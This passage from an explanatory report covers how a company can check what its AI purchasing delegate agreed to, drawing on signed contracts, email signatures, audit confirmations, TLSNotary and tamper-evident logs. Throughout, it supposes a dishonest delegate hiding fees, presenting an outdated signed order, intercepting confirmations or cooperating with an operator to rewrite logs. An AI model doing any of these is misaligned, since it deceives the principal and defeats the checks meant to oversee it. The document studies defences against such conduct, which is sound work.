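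The law also offers the company some protection. In common-law countries, a business that leads outsiders to believe an agent may act for it can be bound by what the agent agrees, even if its private instructions forbade the deal. A supplier that puts an agent on its sales page would struggle to disown an ordinary order at $85 a chair. It would have a better case at $8.50, since a reasonable buyer would suspect an error. The same principle can work against the company. If it gave its delegate a signing key and let suppliers believe that the delegate could place orders, it may owe $360 for a maintenance plan it never wanted.

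### The risk of signing first

When two parties sign a contract by exchanging messages, one of them has to go first. Suppose the delegate signs the chair order for the company and sends it. The supplier now has a signed order, but the company doesn't have the supplier's signature. The supplier can wait to see whether another customer will pay $100 a chair, then sign and hold the company to the order only if nobody will. Meanwhile, the company can't safely buy chairs elsewhere, because the supplier might still sign and leave it with 80.

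An exchange is *fair* if either both sides end up with what they were promised or neither does. Two parties can't guarantee this just by sending each other more messages. Even and colleagues credit the basic argument to Even and Yacobi (1980). At the start neither side has the other's signature, and at the end both do, so some message must be the first to complete a signature. Only its recipient learns anything from it. If the company sends that message to the supplier, the supplier then has the company's signature, but the company doesn't yet have the supplier's, and the supplier can stop replying. Adding confirmations only changes which message creates this imbalance.

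Pagnia and Gärtner reached the same conclusion in 1999 by connecting fair exchange to consensus, the problem of getting computers to agree when some of them may fail. A method of fair exchange without a trusted third party would also solve a version of consensus already proved unsolvable. That proof assumes no limit on how long a message may take. Garbinato and Rickebusch (2010) found that fair exchange is impossible without a participant that everyone trusts, even in a synchronous model, where such limits exist.

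One partial solution is to release the signatures gradually. In the protocol by Even and colleagues, each side creates many pairs of secret strings, and it is committed to the contract once the other side knows both strings of any one pair. The parties first give each other one string from every pair, without the sender learning which one the recipient got. They then reveal all the strings one bit at a time. Each side already knows half of the other's strings, so it will probably notice if the other sends wrong bits. If one side quits, it is at most one bit ahead on each string, so the other needs about twice as much computation to work out the rest.

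The method assumes that both sides have about the same computing power. A supplier that rents a data centre could stop early and compute the missing bits within hours, while the company's laptop might need years. *A fair protocol for signing contracts* avoids this assumption but brings back a third party, a judge whom the parties consult only if one of them is dishonest.

### A third party that acts only when needed

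In the simplest fair method, both sides send their signatures to a trusted third party, which forwards them once it has both. Pagnia, Vogt and Gärtner give the example of two strangers who want to reveal their identities to each other at the same time. But the third party has to handle every deal, which can add delay and cost, and it learns who is trading with whom.

In the late 1990s, Asokan, Schunter and Waidner developed *optimistic* protocols to reduce this burden. Schunter (2000) describes the principle: the third party takes part only if the participants cheat or disagree. Asokan, Shoup and Waidner designed a version for signatures that also handles a crash by either side. Applied to the chair order, it works roughly like this:

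1. The delegate signs a promise to buy on the agreed terms. The promise contains the hash of a secret number that the delegate has chosen.
2. The supplier signs a matching promise to sell, with the hash of its own secret number.
3. The delegate reveals its number.
4. The supplier reveals its number.

Each side's promise becomes a binding signature only when combined with its secret number. If all goes well, both sides have a complete contract after four messages, without contacting the third party.

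If the supplier doesn't reply to the promise to buy, the delegate can ask the third party to cancel. The third party signs a cancellation and refuses any later request from the supplier to complete the deal. If the supplier takes the delegate's number and then goes silent, the delegate sends both promises to the third party, which signs a replacement contract with the same force as the original. The supplier can do the same if the delegate goes silent after receiving the supplier's promise. The third party acts on whichever request arrives first and gives both sides the same answer, so it has to keep reliable records. Both sides also have to trust it not to favour the other.

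The protocol leaves a smaller advantage for one side. After receiving the supplier's promise, the delegate can hold back its number and spend an hour looking for cheaper chairs. If it finds some, it tells the third party that the supplier never replied, and the third party cancels the order. Otherwise it reveals its number and completes the purchase. The supplier could prevent this by going to the third party immediately, but then the protocol would lose its main benefit. Chadha, Mitchell and colleagues prove in *Contract Signing, Optimism, and Advantage* that this trade-off exists in every fair protocol of this kind in which neither side can be left waiting forever. If one party prefers to wait before calling the third party, the other will control the outcome at some point. Their example is a stockbroker who delays a customer's order while looking for a profitable match.

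The delegate could also show one of the supplier's competitors the promise, as proof that someone will sell at $85, and ask for a better price. *Abuse-Free Optimistic Contract Signing*, by Garay, Jakobsson and MacKenzie, presents a protocol under which the delegate could still mention the offer but couldn't prove to the competitor that the supplier had made it.

These protocols are probably more than a $3,400 order needs. Even and colleagues mention a simpler arrangement, a "cancellation center". The company signs first, and the contract takes effect only if neither side cancels within a set period. If the supplier doesn't reply in reasonable time, the company cancels. Alternatively, the supplier could sign first, with a quotation that expires at five o'clock. The company can then shop around until five at the supplier's risk, as sellers often allow anyway. An expiry time needs a trustworthy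 clock, because the company could sign at six and date its acceptance half past four.

### Recording a deal that stalls

Mih's draft, dated 19 July 2026, is more modest. It produces evidence of how far the exchange got, but doesn't guarantee that both sides end up with a signature. In the chair order, the exchange would have four moves.

The delegate first signs a request on the company's behalf. The signed message includes a hash of the request, the supplier's name, the time, a number used only once and the period for which the request is valid. The company can't later deny that it asked for the chairs on those terms.

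The supplier's software then confirms the company's identity and checks the request against fixed rules, which might require the chairs to be in stock and the price to be at least $80. The software has to do both where the order would take effect, such as in the supplier's ordering system, and not only where messages arrive.

In the third move, the supplier signs a response that contains the hash of the request, the result of every rule and the outcome. The outcome might be "executed", "denied" or "escalated" (the software passed the decision to a person). The response also contains a hash of the complete set of rules, so anyone with a copy of the rules could detect if the supplier left out one that the order had failed. A recorded pass on the price rule would also make it harder for the supplier to claim later that $85 was a mistake.

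Finally, each side signs an acknowledgement of the other's statement, which confirms only that the statement arrived. If the supplier's response reports that it delivered 40 chairs, and the delegate acknowledges it although only 36 arrived, the company has not conceded that it received 40. It can dispute the number by signing a further record that links to the earlier one. If acknowledgement implied agreement, delegates would have a reason to withhold it whenever they disagreed, and the supplier would lose its evidence that the response had arrived.

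The list of outcomes fits actions better than promises. In April the supplier can agree to deliver chairs but can't yet deliver them, so "executed" could mean that it has entered the order or shipped the goods. The company could avoid this ambiguity with a more specific request, such as "accept order 2041 on these terms". The list also has no outcome for a counter-offer. A supplier that wanted $90 a chair would have to decline and wait for a new request.

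Mih has separate labels for exchanges that break off:

| Label | What happened to the chair request |
|---|---|
| `delivery_unconfirmed` | The delegate sent it, but nobody can confirm that the supplier got it |
| `counterparty_timeout` | The supplier got it but did not sign a response in time |
| `countersign_refused` | The supplier got it and explicitly refused to sign a response |

A refusal to sell is different from all of these. If the supplier signs a response with the outcome "denied" and the delegate acknowledges it, the exchange is complete, and both sides have good evidence of the refusal. A timeout leaves the company with only its own half of the exchange. Mih uses the term "orphan" for a half that can't be matched to a counterpart, and treats orphans as normal because messages get lost.

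The labels alone are limited evidence, because the company's own software would write them. A delegate that never contacted the supplier could still record a timeout. Mih therefore suggests that the parties register their statements with an independent log, and that the supplier's system sign for each delivery. An optional relay can carry the messages and issue delivery receipts without reading the messages' contents. A signed delivery receipt could help the company show that the supplier had received the request and had time to answer.

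The supplier still gets the company's signature before it has to give its own, so it can wait for a better price until the request's validity period ends. If the request expires after an hour, the supplier has an hour to look for another buyer, and the company can then safely order elsewhere. The draft has no third party that could complete the contract for the company if the supplier stopped replying.

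Mih also expects that it will be years before many businesses can sign. If a buyer can't produce a signed request, a supplier may still sign its own response, but it has to mark the record as having reduced assurance so that nobody can pass it off as signed by both sides. A supplier must also decide in advance whether to accept unsigned requests, because a dishonest buyer might pretend that it can't sign to avoid being held to its order.

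Mih's draft is an individual proposal without formal standing at the Internet Engineering Task Force. It leaves the exact message format for a later version, so two companies that follow it today could produce records that each other's software can't read.

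## Getting the record to the principal without the delegate

Suppose the supplier signs the chair order, including the 15% restocking fee and the maintenance plan, and returns it to the delegate. The delegate can't alter the order unnoticed, but it can keep the file and tell the company that returns are free, which leaves the company with no signature to check. If the company insists on seeing a signed record, the delegate could send an old one. For example, if the supplier signed a version with free returns on 19 April and replaced it with the final version on 20 April, the 19 April version would still pass the check because its signature is genuine.

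The company therefore needs an *independent channel* from the supplier, meaning one where neither the delegate nor its operator can block, change or select what arrives. The addresses must also come from somewhere other than the delegate, because if it tells the supplier where to send the record, or tells the company where to reach the supplier, it can give its own address instead.

### Order confirmations by email

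Many sellers already email the buyer an order confirmation. If the supplier's email lists the restocking fee and goes straight to someone at the company, that person can catch the delegate's mistake within minutes, without any new software.

Anyone can put the supplier's name on an email, so mail systems use a signature called DKIM to detect forgeries. *DomainKeys Identified Mail (DKIM) Signatures* (Crocker, Hansen and Kucherawy, 2011) describes how it works. The supplier's mail server hashes the body of the email and selected header lines, such as the sender and date, and signs the result. The signature includes a domain, such as supplier.example. The company's mail server looks up that domain's public key in the Domain Name System (DNS), the internet's directory of domains, so a forger can't simply include their own key in the email.

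If the check succeeds, the company knows that a server with the domain's key signed the email and that nobody has since changed the signed parts. Attachments are part of the body, so a supplier without special signing software could attach the chair order as a JSON file, and the mail server would sign it along with the message. The signature doesn't cover a web page that the email only links to.

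DKIM is weaker evidence than a signature on the order itself. The domain owner claims only "some responsibility" for the message, and Crocker and colleagues did not intend DKIM as strong proof of who wrote a message or what it contained. An automatic email may also thank the company for its order without accepting it.

The signing domain doesn't have to match the sender's address. A small supplier's email might carry only its mail provider's signature, which would not show that the supplier sent it. A signer can also sign only the first part of the body, so that mailing lists can add text at the end. Someone who handles the email later could then add a false returns policy and, with some formatting tricks, hide the original text completely. Crocker and colleagues suggest that recipients may want to ignore signatures that use this option.

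As with signed orders, a replaced key can make an old email hard to check, and DKIM's designers did not aim to support archiving. When the email arrives, the company should save the original with all its headers, the public key, and the result of the check.

### When the delegate controls the inbox

The supplier sends its confirmation to the address on the order, which the delegate probably filled in. The delegate might have entered an address of its own. Even if it entered the company's address, it may have access to that mailbox, since people often want an assistant to read their mail and track deliveries. With full access, the delegate could delete the confirmation, file it where nobody will look, or answer the supplier's questions in the company's name.

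DKIM would still help if the delegate passed on the original email, because the company could check that nobody had altered it. But the delegate could paste the text into a summary, which removes the signature, or not pass on anything.

Russell Wasendorf, chief executive of the American commodities broker Peregrine Financial Group, intercepted mail to and from his firm's bank. According to Fox (2012), whose company sells electronic confirmations to auditors, Wasendorf ordered all US Bank statements delivered directly to him. MPR News' *Prosecutor* (2012) reports that he also opened a post office box in the bank's name and printed its address on counterfeit statements. Auditors mailed their confirmation forms to the box, and he sent back forged replies with the balance he needed. By the end, the accounts held $215 million less than the forged statement showed. In Fox's account, quoted in Fortune's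 *Preventing a Peregrine repeat for less than a dollar a day* (2012), the scheme collapsed after an industry regulator pressed Wasendorf to let the bank confirm balances electronically.

The chair buyer can set up a separate address for confirmations, such as orders@buyer.example, and keep the delegate out of that mailbox. The company should give the supplier this address directly, not through the delegate, or publish it on its own website. Alternatively, the mail server could copy every incoming message to a second mailbox before the delegate sees it. Neither arrangement is independent if the delegate's operator also runs the company's mail.

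### How auditors ask the other side

Auditors have a problem similar to the chair buyer's. A company reports how much money it has in the bank, and the auditor needs evidence from somebody else. The usual method is *confirmation*, in which the auditor asks the bank or a customer directly.

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) regulates the auditors of American public companies. Under PCAOB's *AS 2310* (2023), which applies to financial years ending on or after 15 June 2025, the auditor must keep control of this process. The auditor chooses what to confirm, makes sure that requests are properly addressed, sends them and receives the replies. Several of the rules have a close equivalent in the chair purchase:

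| Rule for the auditor | Equivalent for the chair buyer |
|---|---|
| Send requests and get replies directly | Write to the supplier from an address the delegate can't use |
| If a reply goes to someone else, ask the sender to send it again | Don't accept a copy that the delegate forwards |
| Treat a reply from an unexpected address as a sign of interception | Check the sender against contact details found independently |
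| Count a purely spoken reply as no reply | After a telephone call, ask for the terms in writing |
| Avoid any intermediary whose safeguards the audited company can override | Avoid a message service that the delegate's operator controls |

The wording of the question also affects how reliable the answer is. PCAOB notes that a blank form, where the bank fills in the balance, may give better evidence than a form that states the balance and asks the bank to agree. If the company asks the supplier, "Please confirm order 2041 with free returns," a careless agent may just reply yes. Asking "What are the terms of order 2041?" makes the supplier look them up, but this takes more effort, so fewer suppliers may reply. A request to reply only if something is wrong gives much weaker evidence, because silence could mean that nobody read it.

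Parmalat, an Italian dairy company that collapsed in 2003, shows what can happen when the auditor loses control of the confirmation channel. The SEC's complaint, described in its *Parmalat Finanziaria S.p.A*, alleges that a Parmalat subsidiary in the Cayman Islands claimed to hold €3.95 billion at Bank of America in New York. The subsidiary's auditors certified its 2002 accounts on the basis of a forged bank confirmation, and the account did not exist. Kahn (2020), in *If Ernst & Young auditors had done this one thing*, reports that Parmalat had directed its auditors, Grant Thornton, to send confirmation requests to an address that actually belonged to one of Parmalat's lawyers.

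Under pressure from the Italian regulator, Grant Thornton asked Bank of America directly about the account. According to Storelli, in *Corporate Governance Failures*, the bank replied on 9 December 2003 with a three-line fax that revealed the forgery.

A digital signature might have stopped the Parmalat forgery, but only if the auditors had got the bank's public key from someone other than Parmalat. Signatures would not have stopped Parmalat from intercepting genuine letters. The chair buyer likewise needs both a signature, so that the delegate can't forge the order, and an independent channel, so that the delegate can't withhold it.

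Rules about confirmation help only if people follow them. Brian Fox, a former auditor who founded a confirmation company, told Kahn that he had never checked a mailing address, fax number or email address supplied by a client, and that nobody had told him to. In the Federal Register (2023), the PCAOB explained that it was replacing its earlier standard partly because of continued inspection findings and enforcement cases, including some in which auditors had failed to keep control of confirmations. If trained auditors skip these checks, a busy office manager probably will too, so it makes sense to automate them.

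### Receipts that the supplier publishes for the principal

Figuera (2026), in *Notarized Agents*, proposes Sello, an automatic channel that is independent of the delegate. Each online service that the delegate uses signs a receipt, encrypts it so that only the principal can read it, and publishes it in a public tamper-evident log. The principal searches the log for these receipts. Figuera compares this to Apple's Find My network, in which passing iPhones report a lost tag's location in encrypted messages that only the tag's owner can read.

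The service needs the company's public key to encrypt the receipt. If it asked the delegate for the key, a dishonest delegate could supply its own, and the company couldn't read the receipt. Sello instead puts the company's key inside the delegate's *authorisation token*, a signed pass that the delegate presents to each service. If the delegate swaps the key, the token's signature will no longer verify. The token can also list the logs where services should publish receipts.

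For the chair order, the supplier's system would do the following:

1. It checks the signature on the delegate's token.
2. It accepts the order or refuses it.
3. It writes a receipt for what happened.
4. It encrypts the receipt with the company's key from the token.
5. It signs the encrypted receipt with the supplier's own key.
6. It sends the result to a log, which returns proof that the receipt is included.

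The company can find, verify and decrypt the receipt without the delegate, but it needs its own copy of the token to find it. Its software hashes the token and queries each log for receipts labelled with that hash. It checks that each receipt names the log it came from and that the proof of inclusion is valid. It then looks up the supplier's key in a registry, checks the signature, and decrypts the receipt with the company's secret key.

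The receipt itself contains very little:

| Field | Contents for the chair order |
|---|---|
| Agent identifier | A code derived from the delegate's token |
| Action type | A call to the supplier's ordering tool |
| Input hash | A hash of the order the delegate sent |
| Output hash | A hash of the supplier's reply |
| Result | "success", "error" or "denied" |
| Timestamp | The time according to the supplier |

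The company can't read the restocking fee from these hashes. It still has to get the order from the delegate or the supplier, but it can now check what it gets. If the delegate hands over a version with free returns, its hash won't match the receipt. If the delegate presents the superseded order of 19 April, the company can see a later receipt from 20 April. If the delegate hands over nothing, the company at least knows an order went through and can ask the supplier for a copy.

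Figuera uses hashes to keep receipts small and to limit what they reveal, but the format allows optional fields that the service defines. The supplier could put the full chair order in one of them, and the encryption would keep it private. This seems worth the extra space for a buyer that wants to know its terms without asking anyone.

Signed receipts are small and quick to create and check. Without optional fields, a receipt takes up 467 bytes, whatever the size of the order. In Figuera's tests on an Apple laptop, a service typically needed about 0.45 milliseconds to create a receipt, and the principal needed about 0.28 milliseconds to check one. Checking 100,000 receipts would take about 32 seconds. The tests used a simulated log on the same machine, so these times don't include sending receipts over a network. A supplier could send them in the background after replying to the delegate.

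The protection depends on who issues the token. If the operator does, it could give the delegate a second token that contains the operator's encryption key. The supplier would then encrypt its receipts to the operator, and the company, which had never seen that token, wouldn't know what to search for. The company would be safer issuing tokens itself or using an issuer unconnected with the operator.

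Publishing receipts also reveals which services signed them, because that is on the label, though the contents are secret. Anyone who has the token can search for the receipts. The chair supplier receives the token, so it could find out which of its competitors the delegate had also contacted, provided they issued receipts too, and use that when haggling over price. A separate token for each supplier would avoid this but require more searches. The company must also keep its secret key, because nobody can read the old receipts without it.

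Other parts of Sello are unfinished. Its registry of suppliers' keys is a temporary design, and Rekor, the existing public log that the first version uses, may need extra software to search by token. A search that finds some receipts also doesn't prove that it found them all.

The biggest obstacle is that suppliers have to take part. Figuera writes that "in 2026, that adoption is zero" and that services currently have no reason to issue these receipts. The measurements therefore show that Sello would need few resources to run, but not how well it would work in a real market.

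### When the supplier won't cooperate

A supplier that issues no receipts and ignores emails may still have a website where customers can view their orders. The simplest solution is for someone at the buying company to log in and read the terms. The PCAOB likewise lets auditors check a bank balance by viewing it directly on the bank's secure website. If the delegate created the account, the buying company should change the password first.

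Relying on a screenshot from the delegate is riskier. The Irish Times' *EY failed to ask for Wirecard bank statements for three years* reports that between 2016 and 2018 the auditor EY accepted screenshots and documents from the payments company Wirecard and a trustee as evidence of cash at a Singapore bank. EY did not check with the bank, which reportedly had no relationship with Wirecard.

Saving the data that the website sent is no better, even though a protocol called TLS encrypts it on the way to the user. *A Comprehensive Review of TLSNotary Protocol* (2024) explains that the server doesn't have to sign what it sends, so the user can't prove to anyone else where the data came from. The website and the user share a secret key during a visit, much as with Basu's HMAC receipts, so a delegate that holds this key could write a false order page that looks just as authentic as the real one.

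TLSNotary is software that solves this problem by adding a witness, called the *verifier*. In the default mode, the delegate and the verifier jointly run the user's side of the connection. Neither has the whole key while the website is sending its data, so the delegate can't invent a page. The delegate can then reveal the delivery date and restocking fee to the verifier while hiding a password or card number. It does this with a zero-knowledge proof, which proves a statement without revealing anything else. In a faster mode, the verifier relays the encrypted traffic between the delegate and the website and checks a proof afterwards, but this requires an extra assumption about the security of the network path.

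The verifier has to be online during the visit and, as TLSNotary's *Zero-knowledge ≠ trustless* (2026) explains, can't be added later. If the delegate ordered the chairs without one, the company can still ask the delegate to reopen the order page with a verifier online, but the supplier may have changed the page by then.

A company that runs the verifier doesn't have to trust another witness. Otherwise it can rely on a *notary*, a third party that acts as the verifier and signs a statement about the visit. Anyone can check the notary's signature later, but they have to trust that the notary didn't help the delegate fabricate the visit, so a notary run by the delegate's operator would be of little use. TLSNotary suggests requiring statements from several independent notaries, so that a dishonest delegate would have to corrupt more than one.

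Even with an honest witness, the delegate chooses what to prove. It could prove that the supplier's home page displays a "free returns" banner, or open the right page and hide the line about the restocking fee. The company should specify in advance which page the delegate must open and which fields it must reveal. The delegate can still refuse, but the company will notice the missing proof and should treat it as a reason to investigate.

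The proof also doesn't show that the supplier agreed to the terms or that the page was correct. The supplier could say that its website had an error, or that the delegate and the notary invented the page. A signed order would be harder to dispute. TLSNotary lists support only for TLS 1.2, with TLS 1.3 still planned, so it won't work with a website that accepts only TLS 1.3.

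## Logs that reveal tampering, and records that never appear

By June, the chair buyer could hold several signed files: the order that the supplier replaced, the final order, the delivery note and a note about the ten returned chairs. Each signature protects only its own file, so if someone removes the delivery note, the other signatures remain valid and the company can't tell that anything is missing.

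A *tamper-evident log* is a list of records that lets anyone who checks it detect a later change or deletion. *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (Haber and Stornetta, 1991) compares the idea to a laboratory notebook, whose numbered, sewn-in pages are hard to remove or replace without leaving traces. Haber and Stornetta wanted the same protection for digital files, which people can edit undetected.

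### A chain of hashes

Their solution was to link the records. In a *hash chain*, each entry contains the hash of the entry before it. A log for the chair order might look like this, with the hashes shortened:

| Entry | Record | Hash of the previous entry |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19 April: order with free returns | None |
| 2 | 20 April: final order with a 15% restocking fee | 7be2… |
| 3 | 14 May: delivery note | c41f… |
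| 4 | 9 June: return of ten chairs | 08d9… |

If someone changes the fee in entry 2 to 0%, the hash of entry 2 is no longer c41f…, but entry 3 still contains c41f…. Deleting entry 2 also causes a mismatch, because entry 3 would then follow entry 1. To hide either change, they have to replace the hash stored in entry 3. That changes the hash of entry 3 itself, so they also have to correct entry 4 and every later entry in the chain.

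*Signed, Hash-Chained Action Receipts for AI Agents* (Sahu, 2026) uses a hash chain to record what an agent does. Each line of the log is a signed receipt for one action and includes a hash of the previous line exactly as the software wrote it. Two programs that compute a receipt's canonical form differently will therefore still get the same result when they check the links.

Sahu's signing software runs beside the agent. In the chair purchase, the agent's operator would therefore probably hold both the key and the only copy of the log. The operator could change entry 2, recompute every later hash and re-sign the later entries within a fraction of a second, and the new chain would pass every check.

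Haber and Stornetta recognised this danger and defended against it by spreading the chain among many people. A time-stamping service gives each client a signed certificate that includes details of the previous client's request. It also tells each client who made the next request. Someone who doubts a certificate can call the next client and check that the two certificates fit together. This works only if clients keep their certificates. More simply, the chair buyer could save the newest hash whenever the log grows. If the operator later rewrites the chain, it will no longer match the saved hash.

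A chain also doesn't reveal that someone has cut entries off its end. If someone removes entry 4, the first three entries still fit together. Sahu's remedy is a signed statement of the number of entries and the hash of the last one. Somebody has to keep this statement outside the log.

### Shorter proofs with a Merkle tree

To check entry 2 against a saved final hash, the company needs every entry in between. Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, estimate that such a check might take 800 MB of data in a log of 80 million events. Their own design needs about 3 KB. It uses a *Merkle tree*, which combines hashes in pairs:

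```
                 root
              /        \
          1–4            5–8
         /   \          /   \
      1–2     3–4    5–6     7–8
      / \     / \    / \     / \
     1   2   3   4  5   6   7   8
```

Each number in the bottom row stands for the hash of one record. The node 1–2 is a hash of the two hashes below it, and the *root* depends on all eight records. The log's operator signs and publishes the root and the number of records.

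Suppose the final chair order is record 2. To prove that the log contains it, the operator sends the company the hash of record 1 and the hashes for records 3–4 and 5–8. The company hashes its own copy of the order and combines the result with each of these in turn. If the final hash matches the published root, the order is in the log. This *inclusion proof* takes three hashes for eight records, and doubling the log adds one more. A log of 1,048,576 records needs 20 hashes, which is 640 bytes with SHA-256.

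A *consistency proof* shows that a log has only grown. If the company saved the root when the log had four records, it already has the hash at 1–4. Once the log has eight records, the operator sends the hash at 5–8, and the company combines the two. If the result matches the new root, nobody has changed, removed or reordered the first four records. Most other sizes need more hashes, but a log of about a million records never needs more than 21.

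The proofs are useless if nobody asks for them. Crosby and Wallach point out that an operator who knows nobody will ever check a particular root can tamper with the records under it. The company's software can skip some roots, as long as each one has some chance of being checked.

### A log with two versions

A dishonest operator could keep two trees, showing the supplier one that contains the chair order and the company one that omits it. The supplier gets a valid inclusion proof, and both trees only ever grow, so neither side's checks fail. The company and the supplier may never think to compare signed roots, but if they did, they could prove the fraud, because an honestly run log never has two different roots for the same number of records.

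Certificate Transparency, the best-known system of this kind, has the same weakness. It is a set of public logs for the certificates that tie websites' keys to their domain names. Browsers such as Chrome and Safari reject a certificate unless a log has signed a promise to include it, so the owner of supplier.example can search the logs for certificates that a fraudster obtained for its domain. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, 2021) concedes that a log could show different views to different people, and that users therefore have to trust it. Researchers have proposed that users exchange the roots they see, but *CTng* (Kong, James and colleagues, 2026) reports that nobody has standardised or deployed such a method.

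According to Valsorda, users of newer logs check an inclusion proof instead of relying on a promise, which a dishonest log could break. Many of these logs also use *witnesses*, independent parties that sign a new root only after checking that its tree extends the last one they saw. *tlog cosignature*, a specification for these signatures, lets users require several of them before they trust an inclusion proof.

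If the company accepts any two signatures from a group of five witnesses, a dishonest operator could get two of them to sign one tree and another two to sign a different one. Requiring three signatures makes this harder, because any two groups of three share at least one witness, who would have to be dishonest too.

It also matters who chooses the witnesses. Haber and Stornetta proposed that the hash of a document should determine which clients must sign its timestamp. If a tenth of all clients are dishonest and the rule picks ten signers, a cheat would have to try about ten billion documents to get ten dishonest ones.

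Witnesses check only how the log grows. If the operator refuses to add the chair order, every witness sees the same tree without it and signs that tree.

### What registration under SCITT certifies

*An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains*, by Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, extends the approach of Certificate Transparency to other kinds of signed statement. The architecture, known as SCITT, became RFC 9943 in 2026 and has the consensus of the Internet Engineering Task Force, unlike the individual drafts by Mih, Farley and Sahu. It deals mainly with software, such as signed lists of a program's components, but its formats can hold other statements.

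The standard defines the format of a signed statement, which names its issuer and subject, and the outer format of the log's receipt. The log must check the issuer's signature, apply its own admission rules, add the statement and return a receipt with an inclusion proof. It must also register those rules as log entries, so that auditors can repeat the checks later. The standard does not specify which kind of tree the log uses, how statements are stored or how the parties learn about new ones.

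Each statement has one signer, so for the chair purchase, the supplier and the company could each register a statement with "order 2041" as its subject. They could register only a hash of the order to keep the price private.

The log's receipt proves that the log accepted a statement from the supplier, and anyone with the log's public key can check it offline. Like a signature, it doesn't prove the statement is true. The order of entries doesn't reliably show which statement the supplier signed first, because statements can reach the log late. The supplier can also replace a statement by registering a new one on the same subject, so the company should look for later versions before it relies on a receipt.

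Issuers can also register some statements and withhold others. Birkholz and colleagues advise people to accept a statement only if it has a receipt from a log they trust, which gives issuers a reason to register the statements they want accepted. If the company refuses to pay for any maintenance plan that isn't in the log, the supplier will want to register the plan, but it has no such reason to register its promise of free assembly.

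### Genuine records and missing ones

*Completeness* means that no relevant record is missing. Inclusion proofs and signatures can't establish completeness because they apply only to the records the company has. Figuera gives the example of a log that holds twenty matching receipts and returns ten. Each of the ten passes every check, but the principal has an incomplete account of what its delegate did.

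Someone may have deleted the missing record, the log may hold it without returning it, or nobody may have made it. The available remedies reveal some of these problems but not others:

| Remedy | Deleted later | Held but not returned | Never made |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbered records | Yes, unless it was the latest | Yes, unless it was the latest | No, unless the number came before the deal |
| Matching the two parties' logs | Yes, if the other party kept a copy | Yes, if the other party shares its copy | Yes, if the other party made a record |
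| Signed exhaustive query results | Only if an earlier result included it | Yes, with proof; a signature alone only helps to expose a lie | No |
| Several logs | Yes, if another log kept it | Yes, if another log returns it | No |
| Matching against bank payments | Only if money moved | Only if money moved | Only if money moved |

A deleted record is the easiest to detect. A company that saved an earlier root of the log's tree can ask for a consistency proof. Numbered receipts also work, even without a tree. If the company finds only receipts 1 and 3 from a supplier, it knows to ask for 2. The supplier has to number each customer's receipts separately, since other customers' orders would otherwise leave gaps. The supplier should also sign a running total from time to time, because a missing latest receipt leaves no gap.

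Some deletions are legitimate, for example when a privacy law limits how long a business may keep personal data. Crosby and Wallach's design allows a log's operator to delete old records under agreed rules and prove that nothing else was deleted.

When a log holds a record but doesn't return it, the operator may be hiding it. It's also possible that the log's search index doesn't cover the field the company searched, or that the company searched the wrong log. Figuera suggests that the operator sign a statement such as "these are all the matching entries as of record 5,000". The operator can still lie, but if the supplier later produces a matching receipt and proves that it was among the first 5,000 records, the company has signed evidence of the lie.

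Crosby and Wallach describe a way to prove that a search result is complete. In their example, each record in a bank's log is labelled with its dollar value, and each node of the tree with the highest value below it. The hashes cover these labels. If a company asks for all orders above $1,000, the log can skip a branch labelled $900 but has to open one labelled $3,400. The log's designers must choose the labels in advance, and the method relies on whoever submits a record to label it correctly. If the records are encrypted, as in Sello, the log can't check the labels, so a supplier could label the chair order $34 and the search would miss it.

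The company could download the whole log, check it against the root and search the copy itself instead of relying on the log's search. For a large public log, this takes a lot of bandwidth and storage.

Publishing every receipt in several logs prevents any single operator from hiding one, provided that the company searches every log. Experience with Certificate Transparency suggests that this protection can be weaker than it looks. Kong and colleagues report that browsers typically require only two logs because each adds overhead. The certificate issuer chooses them from an approved list, so a corrupt issuer can pick logs whose operators will cooperate. Enginsight's *CVE-2026-49834* describes a flaw, since fixed, in a library that checks entries in public logs. The library could count several entries from one log as entries from different logs, so a single compromised log could satisfy a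 rule that required more than one.

### Comparing the two sides' logs

If the delegate buys from a supplier that issues no receipts, the company's search returns nothing, just as it would if the delegate had bought nothing. The company therefore needs evidence from another source to tell whether a purchase took place.

The company could number its purchase authorisations as well as its receipts. It might give the delegate ten authorisations and later account for each one as used or unused, as businesses do with numbered cheques. If a number had been used but had no receipt, a record would be missing. This works only if suppliers refuse orders without a number, and it would not catch a maintenance plan added to an authorised order.

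The supplier's log is another source. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a framework written for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) point out that when agents from different organisations deal with each other, nobody can reconstruct what happened between them unless the organisations' separate logs can be joined. For organisations that operate under shared rules, they recommend a common identity system that links every agent to a responsible party, and a shared log that no participant can secretly alter. Each participant also signs the records of its own agents' actions. The signature doesn't prove that an action happened, but it commits the participant to one account of it.

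In one of their examples, a company authorises its agent to spend $20,000 on servers, then realises that it meant $10,000 and lowers the limit during the negotiation. The agent checked its limit only at the start, so it agrees to a price above the new limit. With joined records, an investigator could see when the company lowered the limit, when the agent last checked it and when the seller accepted. The records would explain the mistake but not undo the deal. To prevent such deals, Reid and colleagues suggest that both agents issue a structured statement of the terms before they commit, and that the deal take effect only after a cooling-off period.

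In the chair purchase, comparing the two agents' logs would probably reveal a maintenance plan that the delegate had left out of its own. But the free assembly may be missing from both logs, and two agents that cooperated could leave out anything.

The supplier also has to agree to share its log. Reid and colleagues base the shared log on AIUC-1, a standard that discusses it within a single organisation, so they offer little evidence that separate companies will run one together. A company that finds a supplier on the open web may have no rules in common with it.

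### Following the money

A bank statement comes from a party outside the deal, so the company can check it without the supplier's cooperation. When the statement shows the first $30 payment for the maintenance plan, the company can look for a matching record and, if it finds none, ask the supplier what the payment was for. This check can reveal a missing record whether someone deleted it, withheld it or never made it.

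The check comes late, however, and reveals little about the terms. A $30 payment doesn't show that eleven more will follow, and the restocking fee doesn't appear in the company's account until the company returns some chairs. If the delegate pays from a balance held by its operator, the bank statement may show only the transfers that top up that balance.

Figuera suggests paying services only if they issue receipts. This is meant to give services a reason to adopt Sello, but it would also ensure that every payment had a receipt. Nobody has yet built this into Sello.

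Figuera also sketches "heartbeat" receipts, which certain services would send at fixed intervals even if the agent had done nothing. A missing heartbeat would be a warning. The operator could block these receipts, so at least some would have to go directly to the principal. A signed monthly statement from a chair supplier, listing every open order, charge and promise, could serve the same purpose. The supplier might still leave something out, but it would then have signed a false statement. The omission could also be an honest mistake, if the supplier had no record of its agent's promise of free assembly.

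## Receipts in agent payment protocols

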